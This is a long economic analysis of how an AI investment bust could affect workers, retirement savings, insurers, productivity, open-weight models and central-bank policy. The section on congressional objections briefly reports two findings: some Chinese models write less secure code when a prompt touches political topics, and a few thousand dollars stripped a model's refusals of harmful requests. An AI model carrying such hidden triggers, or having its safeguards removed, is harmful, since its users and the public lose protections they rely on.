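Workers who lose jobs in a bust would find new ones more easily if employers are short of staff. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, told clients that the November jobs report was "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, but only because 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Employers short of staff would normally have raised pay faster.

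### Losing a job to AI, or to the end of the boom

Workers can lose out because AI succeeds at their tasks or because investment in AI fails. Evidence for the first risk comes from layoffs and hiring in jobs that AI can do. There has been no AI bust yet, so evidence for the second comes from the size of the boom and from earlier busts.

Goldman's economists count 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with about 1.7 million total US layoffs in an ordinary month. The count covers only companies that announced layoffs and cited AI, so it misses those that stopped hiring or did not replace people who left. It may also include companies that would have cut jobs anyway and cited AI because it sounded better than weak sales.

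Employers now blame AI for far fewer planned job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. Economic conditions are now the reason companies give most often for their 2026 cuts. AI may be replacing fewer people, or companies may just be describing their cuts differently.

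Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has pointed out that companies may cut jobs to pay for AI even when AI does not do the work. Those cuts depend on how much companies spend on AI rather than on how good the technology is. If the spending stopped, some companies could afford to hire again, but others would have lost too much money on AI.

Hiring data are a better measure of how AI affects work. In June, Goldman estimated from its model that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, net of the jobs it creates there. Industries that use AI more have also had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bank's economists still thought in August that the effect was "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late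 October saw it spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

Young people are losing out mainly because companies hire fewer of them. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been (Faisal 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Older workers suffer more when they lose their jobs. Goldman found that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

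| Worker | If AI takes over more work | If AI investment collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electrician | More sites to build, for a while | Loses work as sites finish |
| Junior programmer | Fewer openings | Employer cuts staff or closes |
| Customer-service agent | May lose the job | Little direct effect |
| Hotel worker | Little direct effect | Wealthy guests spend less |

Data-centre construction has probably been hiding much of AI's damage to other jobs. It added about 18,000 jobs a month between June and December, while AI eliminated 11,000 a month. But the new jobs rarely go to the people who lost the old ones, because a graphic designer in Chicago can't easily become a pipefitter in Louisiana. If construction only stopped growing, nothing would offset the loss of 11,000 jobs a month. If the extra 319,000 jobs disappeared over 18 months, the combined loss would be about 29,000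 a month.

AI could cost workers their jobs even without a bust. Goldman's economists do not expect a wave of AI layoffs in 2027 but think AI will displace more workers in later years, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). In October, they thought the boost to growth from AI investment was close to its peak, according to *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (IBTimes UK, 2026). By late 2026, 25 percent of US workplaces used AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.

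A bust would not necessarily bring back the jobs lost to AI. A call centre that has replaced half its staff with software has no reason to rehire them just because a chipmaker's shares have halved.

### AI shares in ordinary savings

Many people own AI shares without having chosen them. An index fund buys shares in every company in an index, such as the S&P 500, in proportion to what each company is worth. In October 2025, J.P. Morgan counted 30 AI-linked companies that made up about 44 percent of the S&P 500's value. That percentage has since moved with AI share prices, but anyone with an ordinary American index fund still has a large part of that investment in AI-linked companies.

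A saver's stake in AI companies grows without any new purchases when AI shares rise faster than others. Suppose AI companies make up 20 percent of a fund, and their shares triple while the rest rise by half. AI companies then make up a third of the fund. Rising prices accounted for around 70 percent of the increase in euro area investors' holdings of US shares between 2015 and 2025, and new purchases for the rest, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026).

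Euro area households own €440 billion of US technology shares, mostly through funds, and often don't know how much of that money depends on a few companies, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Even a fund that follows the MSCI World index, which covers shares in more than 20 rich countries, had about a quarter of its money in seven American technology companies in late 2025.

Now take a retirement account with 60 percent of its money in an index fund, and suppose that 45 percent of the fund is in AI-linked shares. If those shares halve and everything else keeps its value (an illustrative case), the account loses:

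0.60 × 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.135, or 13.5 percent

A 13.5 percent loss on a $300,000 account is $40,500, and the account then has to grow by 15.6 percent to recover. The other shares in the account would probably fall too. If they dropped by 15 percent, the total loss would be about 18.5 percent.

The loss depends heavily on age, because savers usually move from shares into bonds as they get older. Many American workplace plans do this automatically, holding around 90 percent in shares for workers in their twenties and about half by retirement. The table shows what the same halving of AI-linked shares would do to three savers with invented balances.

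| Age | Account | In the index fund | Loss | Paid in or drawn out each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $40,000 | 90% | $8,100 (20%) | $8,000 in |
| 58 | $300,000 | 60% | $40,500 (13.5%) | $12,000 in |
| 70 | $300,000 | 40% | $27,000 (9%) | $15,000 out |

The 30-year-old loses the largest share of the account but can replace it with about a year's contributions. The 58-year-old would need more than three years' contributions to replace the loss and plans to retire in less than ten years. The 70-year-old loses the equivalent of nearly two years' income from the account and no longer contributes.

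### Insurers and pension funds

Insurers and pension funds own many of the same shares and also lend through private credit funds. AI deals made up more than a third of private credit deals in 2025, up from 17 percent earlier, according to The Portugal Post (2026).

In *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), ECB economists tested how a private credit crisis would affect euro area institutions. They assumed that 10 percent of ordinary borrowers would default and lenders would lose half of what those borrowers owed, while 30 percent of software companies would default and lenders would lose 80 percent. They then added defaults by software companies that had borrowed in other risky debt markets. Finally, they assumed that investors would panic, with shares falling 30 percent and high-yield bonds losing 25 percent of their value.

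The table's first two columns of figures come from that study. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* gives the losses for insurers and pension funds, and the last column is a rough conversion into euros.

| | Private credit holdings | Share of total assets | Simulated loss | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | €211 billion | 2.3% | About 4% of assets | About €370 billion |
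| Pension funds | €52 billion | 1.4% | 5–6% of assets | €190–220 billion |
| Banks | €62.5 billion | 0.2% | At most 1.3% of equity | At most €33 billion |

Very little of the pension funds' loss comes from private credit, and the rest comes from other markets, mainly shares. Even if all their private loans had gone to software companies, they would lose 24 percent of those loans (30 percent of 80 percent), or about 0.3 percent of their total assets. By the same arithmetic, insurers would lose less than 0.6 percent of their assets directly. European regulators, using a broader definition of private credit, found that it made up 5.8 percent of insurers' assets in mid-2025, which would raise their maximum direct loss to 1.4 percent.

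Cera and colleagues found that a few large insurers and banks hold most of the private credit, so averages understate these institutions' exposure. Exposure is higher in Germany, France and the Netherlands. The researchers think insurers and pension funds can generally absorb the losses because they invest for decades and their customers can't all withdraw at once.

The simulation differs from an AI bust because software companies default for a different reason. Investors worry about them partly because better AI could take their customers, so private lenders could lose money on software companies if AI succeeds and on data centres if it disappoints. The simulation also assumes that shares fall 30 percent, less than the 49 percent the S&P 500 fell in the dotcom crash between 2000 and 2002. If pension funds' losses grew in proportion to a fall that large, they would lose about 8 to 10 percent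 of their assets.

Who pays for those losses depends on the type of pension. If a fund has promised a fixed income, the employer, future members or sometimes taxpayers must cover the loss, and the pensioner's income may not change. In an American 401(k), a workplace account whose value depends on its investments, the saver bears the whole loss. People who put savings directly into private credit funds also face limits on withdrawals, often 5 percent of a fund's assets each quarter, so if investors ask for 10 percent, each gets half of their request.

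### Who owns the shares

In 2025, the richest tenth of American households owned about 87 percent of the shares and share funds that households hold directly, according to the Federal Reserve. The table shows what each group would lose, on average, for every $1 trillion that households lose on those shares.

| Households by wealth | Share of the total | Average loss per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 87% | $65,000 |
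| Next 40% | 12% | $2,200 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $150 |

The Fed counts savings in workplace retirement plans separately, and middle-income households own more of those, so their loss would be larger. But only 54 percent of American families had a retirement account in the Fed's 2022 survey.

A $10 trillion loss of household wealth would cost an average household in the poorer half about $1,500. A worker who earns $1,200 a week and is out of work for 15 weeks loses $18,000 in pay, before unemployment benefits. A bust could therefore hurt poorer households mostly through their jobs, even though richer households would bear almost all of the wealth losses.

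Households headed by someone aged 55 or over own roughly four-fifths of the shares held by households, while those headed by someone under 40 own well under a tenth. Younger people have therefore gained little from rising AI shares, and they have had the most trouble getting hired in jobs exposed to AI. A bust would let them buy shares more cheaply, if they still had wages to save from.

The households that would lose most in a bust also gained most from the boom. If the $7 trillion rise in the US stock market between late 2025 and mid-2026 had all gone to American households in proportion to their stock holdings, the richest tenth would have gained about $450,000 per household and the poorest half about $1,000.

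A bust can also leave people who bought late in the boom with a loss while earlier investors give up only part of their gains. Suppose one saver paid $50,000 for index-fund units that are now worth $100,000, and another invested $50,000 last month. If AI-linked shares make up 45 percent of the fund and lose half their value while the other shares hold steady, the fund falls by 22.5 percent. The first saver then has $77,500, still more than the units cost, while the second has $38,750.

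### How long would savers have to wait?

Financial advisers often tell people to keep their shares in a crash because prices eventually recover. This is good advice for someone who is still saving. Suppose a fund's price falls from $100 to $50 and then returns to $100. A worker who invests $1,000 before the fall and another $1,000 at the bottom ends up with 30 units worth $3,000. Without the fall, the same payments would have bought 20 units worth $2,000.

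But recovery can take a long time. The Nasdaq Composite index closed at a record on 10 March 2000, fell 78 percent by October 2002 and did not close above its old record until April 2015. Consumer prices rose by nearly 40 percent in those 15 years, so after inflation the index was still more than a quarter below its old record, not counting dividends. Cisco's shares did not pass their March 2000 record until December 2025.

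A broad index fund did better after the dotcom crash. The S&P 500 regained its 2000 high in 2007, fell below it again in the financial crisis and passed it for good in 2013. Dividends helped investors recover their losses sooner. But technology companies made up about a third of the index at its 2000 peak, while AI-linked companies made up about 44 percent of it in October 2025, so the index may offer less protection now than it did then.

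People who have to sell during the slump don't get all their money back even if prices recover fully. A retiree who has 1,000 units worth $100 each and draws $5,000 a year would normally sell 150 units over three years. If the price fell to $50 for those three years, she would have to sell 300. When the price returned to $100, she would have $70,000 left, instead of the $85,000 she would have had if the price had never fallen.

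Workers who lose their jobs in a bust stop paying into their retirement accounts when shares are cheap, and some have to sell shares at low prices to cover rent, even decades before they retire. Americans who withdraw from a 401(k) before age 59½ usually pay income tax plus a 10 percent penalty, so a laid-off electrician who needs $10,000 may have to sell $13,000 of shares.

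## Would the productivity gains survive if the firms failed?

When Nvidia's shares nearly halved in the autumn of 2026, the AI models that accountants and programmers use at work kept running. Productivity depends on what customers can do with the technology, not on a supplier's share price, which reflects the earnings investors expect. Most of today's gains could therefore survive the failure of AI suppliers, as happened with Britain's railways and the early internet. Future gains are less safe, because new chips and models need funding and the firms that survive a bust may charge more.

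### What happens to a failed lab

A company can go bankrupt without closing. When the American telephone company WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, then the largest case in US history, its network kept carrying calls and internet traffic. The company left bankruptcy in 2004, and Verizon later bought it.

A buyer could easily take over an AI lab's models, because they are files it can copy to its own computers. Staff are harder to keep, since rivals will offer them jobs as soon as their shares in the lab lose value. The data centres mostly belong to other companies, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which would have to find new tenants or hand the buildings to their lenders.

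The effect on customers depends on what the buyer wants. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before. Its chatbot stayed online. But when HP bought the assets of the start-up Humane for $116 million in February 2025, the $699 AI devices Humane had sold stopped working within days.

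Customers of the two biggest labs have some protection. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and a 2025 agreement lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032.

### Which losses would slow users down

A pause in service would do little damage nationally. By the survey estimate for early 2026, generative AI saves 2.16 percent of US working hours. If a lab that provided a third of those savings went offline for two weeks and none of its customers switched, the country would lose about 0.03 percent of a year's working hours. Individual companies could be disrupted for longer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery firm, told congressional investigators it could take up to six months to replace a model built into a larger system. DoorDash said it could move most other uses almost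 immediately.

Higher prices would matter most where AI does the work without a person. Suppose an accountant's time costs her firm $60 an hour and AI saves her two hours a week, worth about $520 a month. If the subscription goes from $30 to $90 a month, the firm will keep paying. A company that uses AI to sort ten million emails a month gains much less from each email and may go back to simpler software.

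Cutting research would not hurt users at first, but it would hurt them most in the long run. In the 2025 experiment with consultants and managers, people took about 8 percent less time for each year later their model was released. At that rate, a two-year halt in research would deny users a further time saving of about 15 percent. Productivity could still grow during the halt, because at least half of American workers use AI on fewer than 3 percent of their tasks. A hospital that has not yet reorganised its work around 2026 models could gain from them for years, even if nobody trained a better one.

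### Railways after 1845

British investors rushed into railways in the mid-1840s, and construction spending reached 6 to 7 percent of national income in 1847. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the network and its traffic kept growing.

| | 1845 | 1850 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of railway open in Britain | 2,400 | 6,100 | 9,100 |
| Passenger journeys a year | 30 million | 67 million | Over 150 million |

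Investors lost money because companies had built competing railway lines and overpaid for land. Once a line was open, closing it would not recover that money, so the company was better off running any train whose fares covered coal, wages and repairs, even if the fares would never repay the shareholders. Passengers got a service they would not have had if investors had judged the profits correctly.

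The same logic applies to a $4.5 million rack of AI chips, which must earn about $1.4 million a year to repay its owner. If that owner goes bankrupt and the lender sells the rack for $1.5 million, the new owner needs only about $0.6 million a year and can charge less than half as much. *The Cost of Abundance* (Hunchfox, 2026), an anonymous blogger's forecast to 2030, predicts that some data centres will sell for far less than they cost to build while AI keeps running.

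The productivity gains from Britain's railways took decades to build up. The economic historian Timothy Leunig estimated that railways accounted for about a sixth of the country's productivity growth from 1843 to 1912. They are also an imperfect test of whether such gains survive when firms fail, because many weak companies merged with stronger ones before failing.

### American productivity after 2000

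US labour productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1996 to 2000 and by nearly 3.5 percent a year from 2001 to 2004, after the dotcom crash. In 2002, the year the Nasdaq hit bottom, it grew by more than 4 percent, faster than in any year of the boom.

Investors lost most of their money on internet shares in the dot-com crash, but shops, banks and wholesalers still had their computers and were learning to use them. Amazon's customers kept buying books even though its shares fell by more than 90 percent.

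The crash itself probably caused some of the productivity growth. US employers cut more than 2.5 million jobs between early 2001 and the summer of 2003, and output per hour rises when a firm makes as much with fewer people. Stephen Oliner, Daniel Sichel and Kevin Stiroh found that information technology contributed less to growth after 2000 than before, and that firms had also restructured and cut costs because their profits were under pressure. Such gains do not offset a shock for the people who lose their jobs. They also did not last, and productivity growth slowed from 2005.

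### What wears out

Trains still run through tunnels that Victorian investors paid for, but AI chips may be worth little after four to eight years. Suppose servers make up 60 percent of a data centre's cost and last five years, while the building and power connection last 20. After five years, a data centre that cost $1 billion would be worth $300 million, all of it in the building and power connection, which can't run a model without new servers. After that, the productivity gains continue only if users pay enough to replace the servers.

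Replacing them should cost much less than the first set did. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of getting a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Even at the slower rate, the same work would cost about a fourteenth as much after five years. But part of that decline comes from research and competition between labs, and a bust would weaken both.

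The most durable product of the AI boom may be knowledge. The economist Brad DeLong has quoted a passage that imagines a bust leaving behind worthless share options and written-off chips, along with slightly better power grids and several million collections of "fairly useful code". Trained models don't wear out either, but they become outdated. A model trained in 2026 won't include the tax rules of 2029, so someone would have to supply the text.

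### Open-weight models as a substitute

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer goes bankrupt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, since websites can remove a model but cannot delete the copies people already have. But the developer cannot make users install fixes, and a bankrupt developer won't write any.

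Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since closed models reached the same score. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at four months on its general index. The gap on cyber tasks was six to seven months in October, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

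The lag used to be much longer. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and open models did not match it until July 2024. DeepSeek V3 then matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 both open and closed models could handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models could handle tasks of eight to 12 hours. So if every closed lab shut tomorrow, users would lose a few months of progress but keep nearly all the abilities they rely on.

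Many companies have already switched to open-weight models for some of their work. The congressional report that covers DoorDash found that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer messages a day, and the coding company Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor software on one from Moonshot. Researchers have moved too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers using a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026, about level with all the open-weight families combined.

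Chinese AI shares have already crashed. Baker (2026), in *China's AI Bubble Burst*, noted at the end of October that the STAR50, an index of Chinese technology companies, had fallen 40 percent in about four months and lost $480 billion in value. Five weeks later the best open-weight model was still Chinese and only three months behind. That is encouraging, but some Chinese labs are not in the index, and a lab can keep spending for a while after share prices fall.

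A long bust would be harder on open models. Mozilla checked 16 notable releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data, so users can adapt these models but cannot rebuild them, and someone still has to pay for new ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will adopt open models mostly for repetitive tasks, and describes their long-term future as more a question of economics than of ability.

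Chinese models may also depend on the American labs they would replace. In a joint report on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party attribute much of China's apparent progress to "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect those answers from American models. If so, the failure of the American labs would also slow the development of their Chinese replacements.

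### The objections in Congress

The committees' chairmen compare Chinese AI models to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that small American phone companies bought. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. AI models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, and ordinary tests may miss this. Depending on Chinese models is also risky because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. The chairmen also warn about cyberattacks. Zhipu, a Chinese lab, released a model that can build complete attacks by itself, and spending an estimated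 $4,400 reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report recommending that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and build up American open models instead.

The risk of hidden behaviour is the strongest reason to keep these models out of a power grid. It is a weaker objection for a company that summarises customer calls on American servers, as Airbnb does. The cyber objection gives American companies no reason to avoid the models, since a criminal can download Zhipu's model whether or not Airbnb uses it. As for dependence, companies can keep using the version they already have if the next model comes with a tighter licence, but that version will gradually fall behind.

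Broad restrictions would also remove the main substitute for the American labs. If a lab failed after a ban, its customers could switch to Amazon's Ergo or another American open model. They would then be about six months behind the frontier instead of three, which is a small loss for most office work.

### Cheap AI and the labs' revenue

In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, Dean Baker (2026) argues that the substitutes are good enough to ruin the labs. He thinks almost nobody needs the most advanced models, for which American labs charge as much as $40 per million tokens of output. (A token is about three-quarters of a word.) Cheap models, including small ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, cost about 50 cents per million. At that price, earning $500 billion a year would require selling a quintillion tokens a year. Baker calculates that this is enough for 75 trillion 20-page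 papers, or about 25 a day for every person on Earth.

The arithmetic is right, but people use tokens for much more than papers. A model may generate thousands of words of reasoning before a short answer, and software agents process text all day. Google alone was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, counting both input and output. A quintillion a year is about 60 times that rate, which is large but not absurd for an industry growing this fast.

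Baker's price comparison is less convincing because the ranges come from Google's Gemini chatbot, and the 50-cent models are small and compete with the labs' own small models. Mozilla found that the open model closest to the leader cost 60 percent as much.

Customers also care about more than the price of a token. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of coding with AI costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. If a programmer's time costs $80 an hour, the American model is worth the extra $9.50 if it saves at least about seven more minutes per hour. This helps explain why Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in 2026 even though cheap Chinese models were available.

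In another article in *On the Money*, Baker (2026) estimates that the labs need revenue of $1 trillion a year or more to break even. That looks too high, because if OpenAI and Anthropic spread their planned and promised spending of about $1.75 trillion over five years, they would need about $350 billion a year for computing, plus staff and other costs. Their revenue is still far below that, and both labs' growth slowed in late 2026, so Baker could still be right that they won't break even.

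If he is right, most of the lost revenue would stay with customers. Suppose people would have paid the labs $500 billion a year for a certain amount of AI, and competition cuts the bill to $100 billion. The labs' investors lose $400 billion a year, and customers save the same amount. This transfer does not by itself make the world more productive. Productivity rises when the lower price leads people to use AI for work that was not worth automating before, such as translating every letter a village school sends to parents.

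Low prices also leave less money for research. Someone who uses AI for routine work might never notice, but a drug company waiting for a better model would.

### If a few firms survive with market power

A bust could also have the opposite effect on prices. If it leaves only two or three strong suppliers, they may be able to keep much of the gain. How much they can charge depends on the best alternative:

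highest price = price of the substitute + extra value of the better model

Suppose the leading model saves an engineer 20 hours a month, an open model saves 15, and each hour is worth $80. The open model costs $50 a month to run. The leading supplier can charge up to $450, which is that $50 plus $400 for the five extra hours its model saves. At that price, the engineer's firm gains $1,150 a month with either model. With no open model, the supplier could charge almost $1,600 and leave the firm with almost no gain.

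| Hours a month that the open model saves | Most the leading supplier can charge | What the engineer's firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $450 | $1,150 |
| 5 | $1,250 | $350 |
| No open model | $1,600 | 0 |

An open model therefore protects even customers who never use it from higher prices. This protection weakens as the model falls further behind, so the gap of three or four months matters a great deal.

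Suppliers can rarely charge each customer the most they would pay. In a textbook market where demand falls steadily as the price rises and each extra user costs the same to serve, a single seller takes half of the possible gain as profit and users keep a quarter. The last quarter is lost because the high price deters some people who value AI at more than it costs to provide. Market power would therefore make the productivity gain smaller as well as less evenly shared.

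The suppliers' profits still count in GDP, so a country where the suppliers are based could appear to have offset a shock even though its households paid more for AI. A country that imports its AI would pay the higher prices without receiving the profits.

There is little sign of this kind of pricing in 2026. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that customers move between open and closed models as prices and abilities change. But investors fund much of that competition, and a bust would make them less willing to. American labs could fail or merge just as Chinese ones started to charge for their best models. Models already downloaded would then be the only check on prices, and that check would weaken every year.

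### When the gains outlast the firms

1. Somebody solvent has to take over the models and chips quickly, or users need copies of their own. This is likely for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose big partners already run their models.
2. Customers have to pay more than it costs to run the service, leaving aside what it cost to build. Anthropic nearly covers its research costs as well. OpenAI does not, so a new owner would probably train fewer new models and might limit free use.
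3. Users need a real alternative that is legal, not far behind and quick to adopt. Open-weight models meet this condition for most work in December 2026.
4. Someone has to keep paying for new chips and research. Google can do so from its advertising profits, and governments may want to for military reasons, but progress would probably be slower with fewer labs.
5. The businesses that use AI have to be able to invest in changing how they work, and that depends on whether a bust damages lenders.

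After 2000, when shareholders bore most of the losses, American firms went on reorganising around computers. British output per hour had been growing by about 2 percent a year before the banking crisis of 2008, but grew by only about 0.5 percent a year over the next decade. Economists still disagree about how much of that slowdown was due to scarce credit, but a bakery that cannot get a loan is unlikely to spend a year retraining its staff, even if the software is cheap.

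## What could governments and central banks do?

Central banks usually cut interest rates in a bust, and cheap credit could make it easier for businesses to keep adopting AI. In early December 2026, however, investors put the chance of a rate rise at the Federal Reserve's meeting on 8 and 9 December at 90.9 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week’s Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026). RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) forecast a policy rate of 4 to 4.25 percent. ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026) expected officials to signal at least one more rise for 2027.

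With its rate just above 4 percent, the Fed could cut by about four percentage points before reaching zero, compared with the roughly five points it cut in 2007 and 2008. But US consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent over the year, so the policy rate after inflation would be only about 0.4 percent, compared with more than 3 percent in the late 1990s.

### One interest rate for two shocks

An oil shock calls for a higher interest rate, to stop expensive fuel from pushing up wages and other prices, while an investment bust calls for a lower one. A central bank has only one policy rate, so it cannot do both at once.

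The economist John Taylor proposed a formula in 1993 that roughly describes how the Fed sets its rate:

policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain, so it is negative in a slump. The table uses invented figures and a neutral rate of 1 percent.

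| Situation | Inflation | Output gap | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Oil shock only | 4% | 0 | 6% |
| Investment bust only | 1% | −3% | 0% |
| Both | 3.5% | −3% | 3.75% |

In a bust alone, the formula gives an interest rate of zero. If an oil shock hits as well, it gives 3.75 percent, close to the Fed's actual rate in December 2026. Borrowers would then get almost no relief, even though the slump is just as deep.

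Economists at the BIS think central banks should usually "look through" a temporary supply shock, which means accepting a one-off rise in prices. Higher interest rates cannot produce more oil, and they further reduce incomes that the shock has already cut. If the Fed ignored the oil shock and treated inflation as 2 percent, the formula would give a rate of 1.5 percent for the double shock. But the BIS economists add that the case for looking through a shock weakens when it lasts and people come to expect inflation. By December the oil shock had lasted nine months, and American consumers already expected inflation to stay well above 2 percent.

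A bust would also reduce inflation. RSM thinks the Fed is raising rates to cool "torrid aggregate demand", and data-centre orders are part of that demand. If the orders stopped, the Fed could probably cut rates within months, though it might not see the need at first. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, explains that AI raises demand and supply together, which makes it hard to tell an overheating economy from a more productive one.

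The Fed also doesn't control the ten-year bond yield, which matters more to builders and home buyers than the Fed's own rate and was still about 5 percent in early December 2026. Between September and December 2024, the Fed cut its rate by one percentage point, but the ten-year yield rose by almost as much.

The Fed can support lenders while keeping rates high. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it offered banks loans against their government bonds, and ten days later it raised its rate by a quarter of a point. Such loans can stop a panic among sound banks, but they cannot make up for an AI lab's lack of customers. Since 2010, US law has also barred the Fed from making emergency loans to rescue a single failing company.

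Governments could spend more instead, but they have less room than they used to. The BIS calculates that rich countries' deficits, excluding interest payments and adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9 percent of GDP since 2022, up from 1.1 percent over the previous two decades.

### If AI changes interest rates for good

Nobody can observe the neutral rate, and AI may be moving it. If it rose from 1 percent to 2, every rate in the table would be one percentage point higher. BIS economists simulated AI's effect on the neutral rate in a model where households are either workers or owners of capital and AI can take over a growing share of tasks.

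| BIS scenario | Growth | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Limited productivity boost | Faster by a constant margin | Higher |
| AI that improves itself | Keeps accelerating | Higher |
| Too few customers | Rises, then falls below 2% | Higher at first, then lower than before AI |

In the last scenario, workers displaced by AI spend less, and the income they lose goes to owners of capital, who spend less of it. As their market shrinks, firms no longer find it profitable to automate the next task, even though the technology could do it. Which scenario comes true depends partly on how much AI profits rely on consumers and how quickly AI equipment goes out of date. The BIS economists describe both as uncertain.

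Many financial firms expect higher rates. Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, both think a successful AI boom would raise the neutral rate, according to a Reuters column. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* finds little existing evidence for that view. PIMCO mainly manages bonds, which gain value when rates fall, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

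Higher interest rates would make AI less likely to shrink public debt. If AI raised both growth and the interest rate by one percentage point, a government's existing debt would be no easier to carry. According to the BIS, bond yields in many countries have already risen above GDP growth after years well below it. A loss of faith in AI would probably push long-term rates down again, which would help governments and home buyers, but it would hurt shareholders.

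### The case for rescuing AI firms

If rate cuts came late, AI firms might ask for direct help. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, cites a J.P. Morgan analysis of who could pay for $5 trillion of AI infrastructure. The analysts found sources for all but $1.4 trillion, which they labelled "Need for Alternative Capital/Government".

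Supporters of a rescue could cite national security, since armies and intelligence agencies use the labs' models. In 1971 Congress set a precedent by guaranteeing $250 million of loans to Lockheed, then the largest US defence contractor. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the government made a small profit from the fees it charged.

They could also point to customers who depend on the service. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and disrupted airports and hospitals. AI is now part of the cloud services that run much of the economy, so the sudden failure of a large supplier could be worse.

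Another argument is that rescuing one lab early might cost less than rescuing lenders such as insurers and banks later, if it kept the lab's landlords paying their debts. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a broader version of this argument in November 2025, when he wrote that a reversal of AI investment "would risk recession".

### The case against

*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, answers each of these arguments. Its weakest reply is that generative AI is too unreliable to matter for security or productivity. That claim is out of date, given the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests and Anthropic's revenue.

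The strongest argument for putting a failing AI lab through bankruptcy is that it could keep operating while a court reduced its debts, as WorldCom did. A big bank is hard to put through bankruptcy because the process freezes deposits that people need to pay their bills, but an AI lab holds no deposits. This argument does not depend on how good AI is.

The jobs argument for a rescue is also weaker than it was for carmakers. General Motors employed 242,000 people in 2008, while OpenAI employs roughly 4,000 and CoreWeave about 2,200. Those figures leave out data-centre builders, but a government can support them without saving the lab that hired them.

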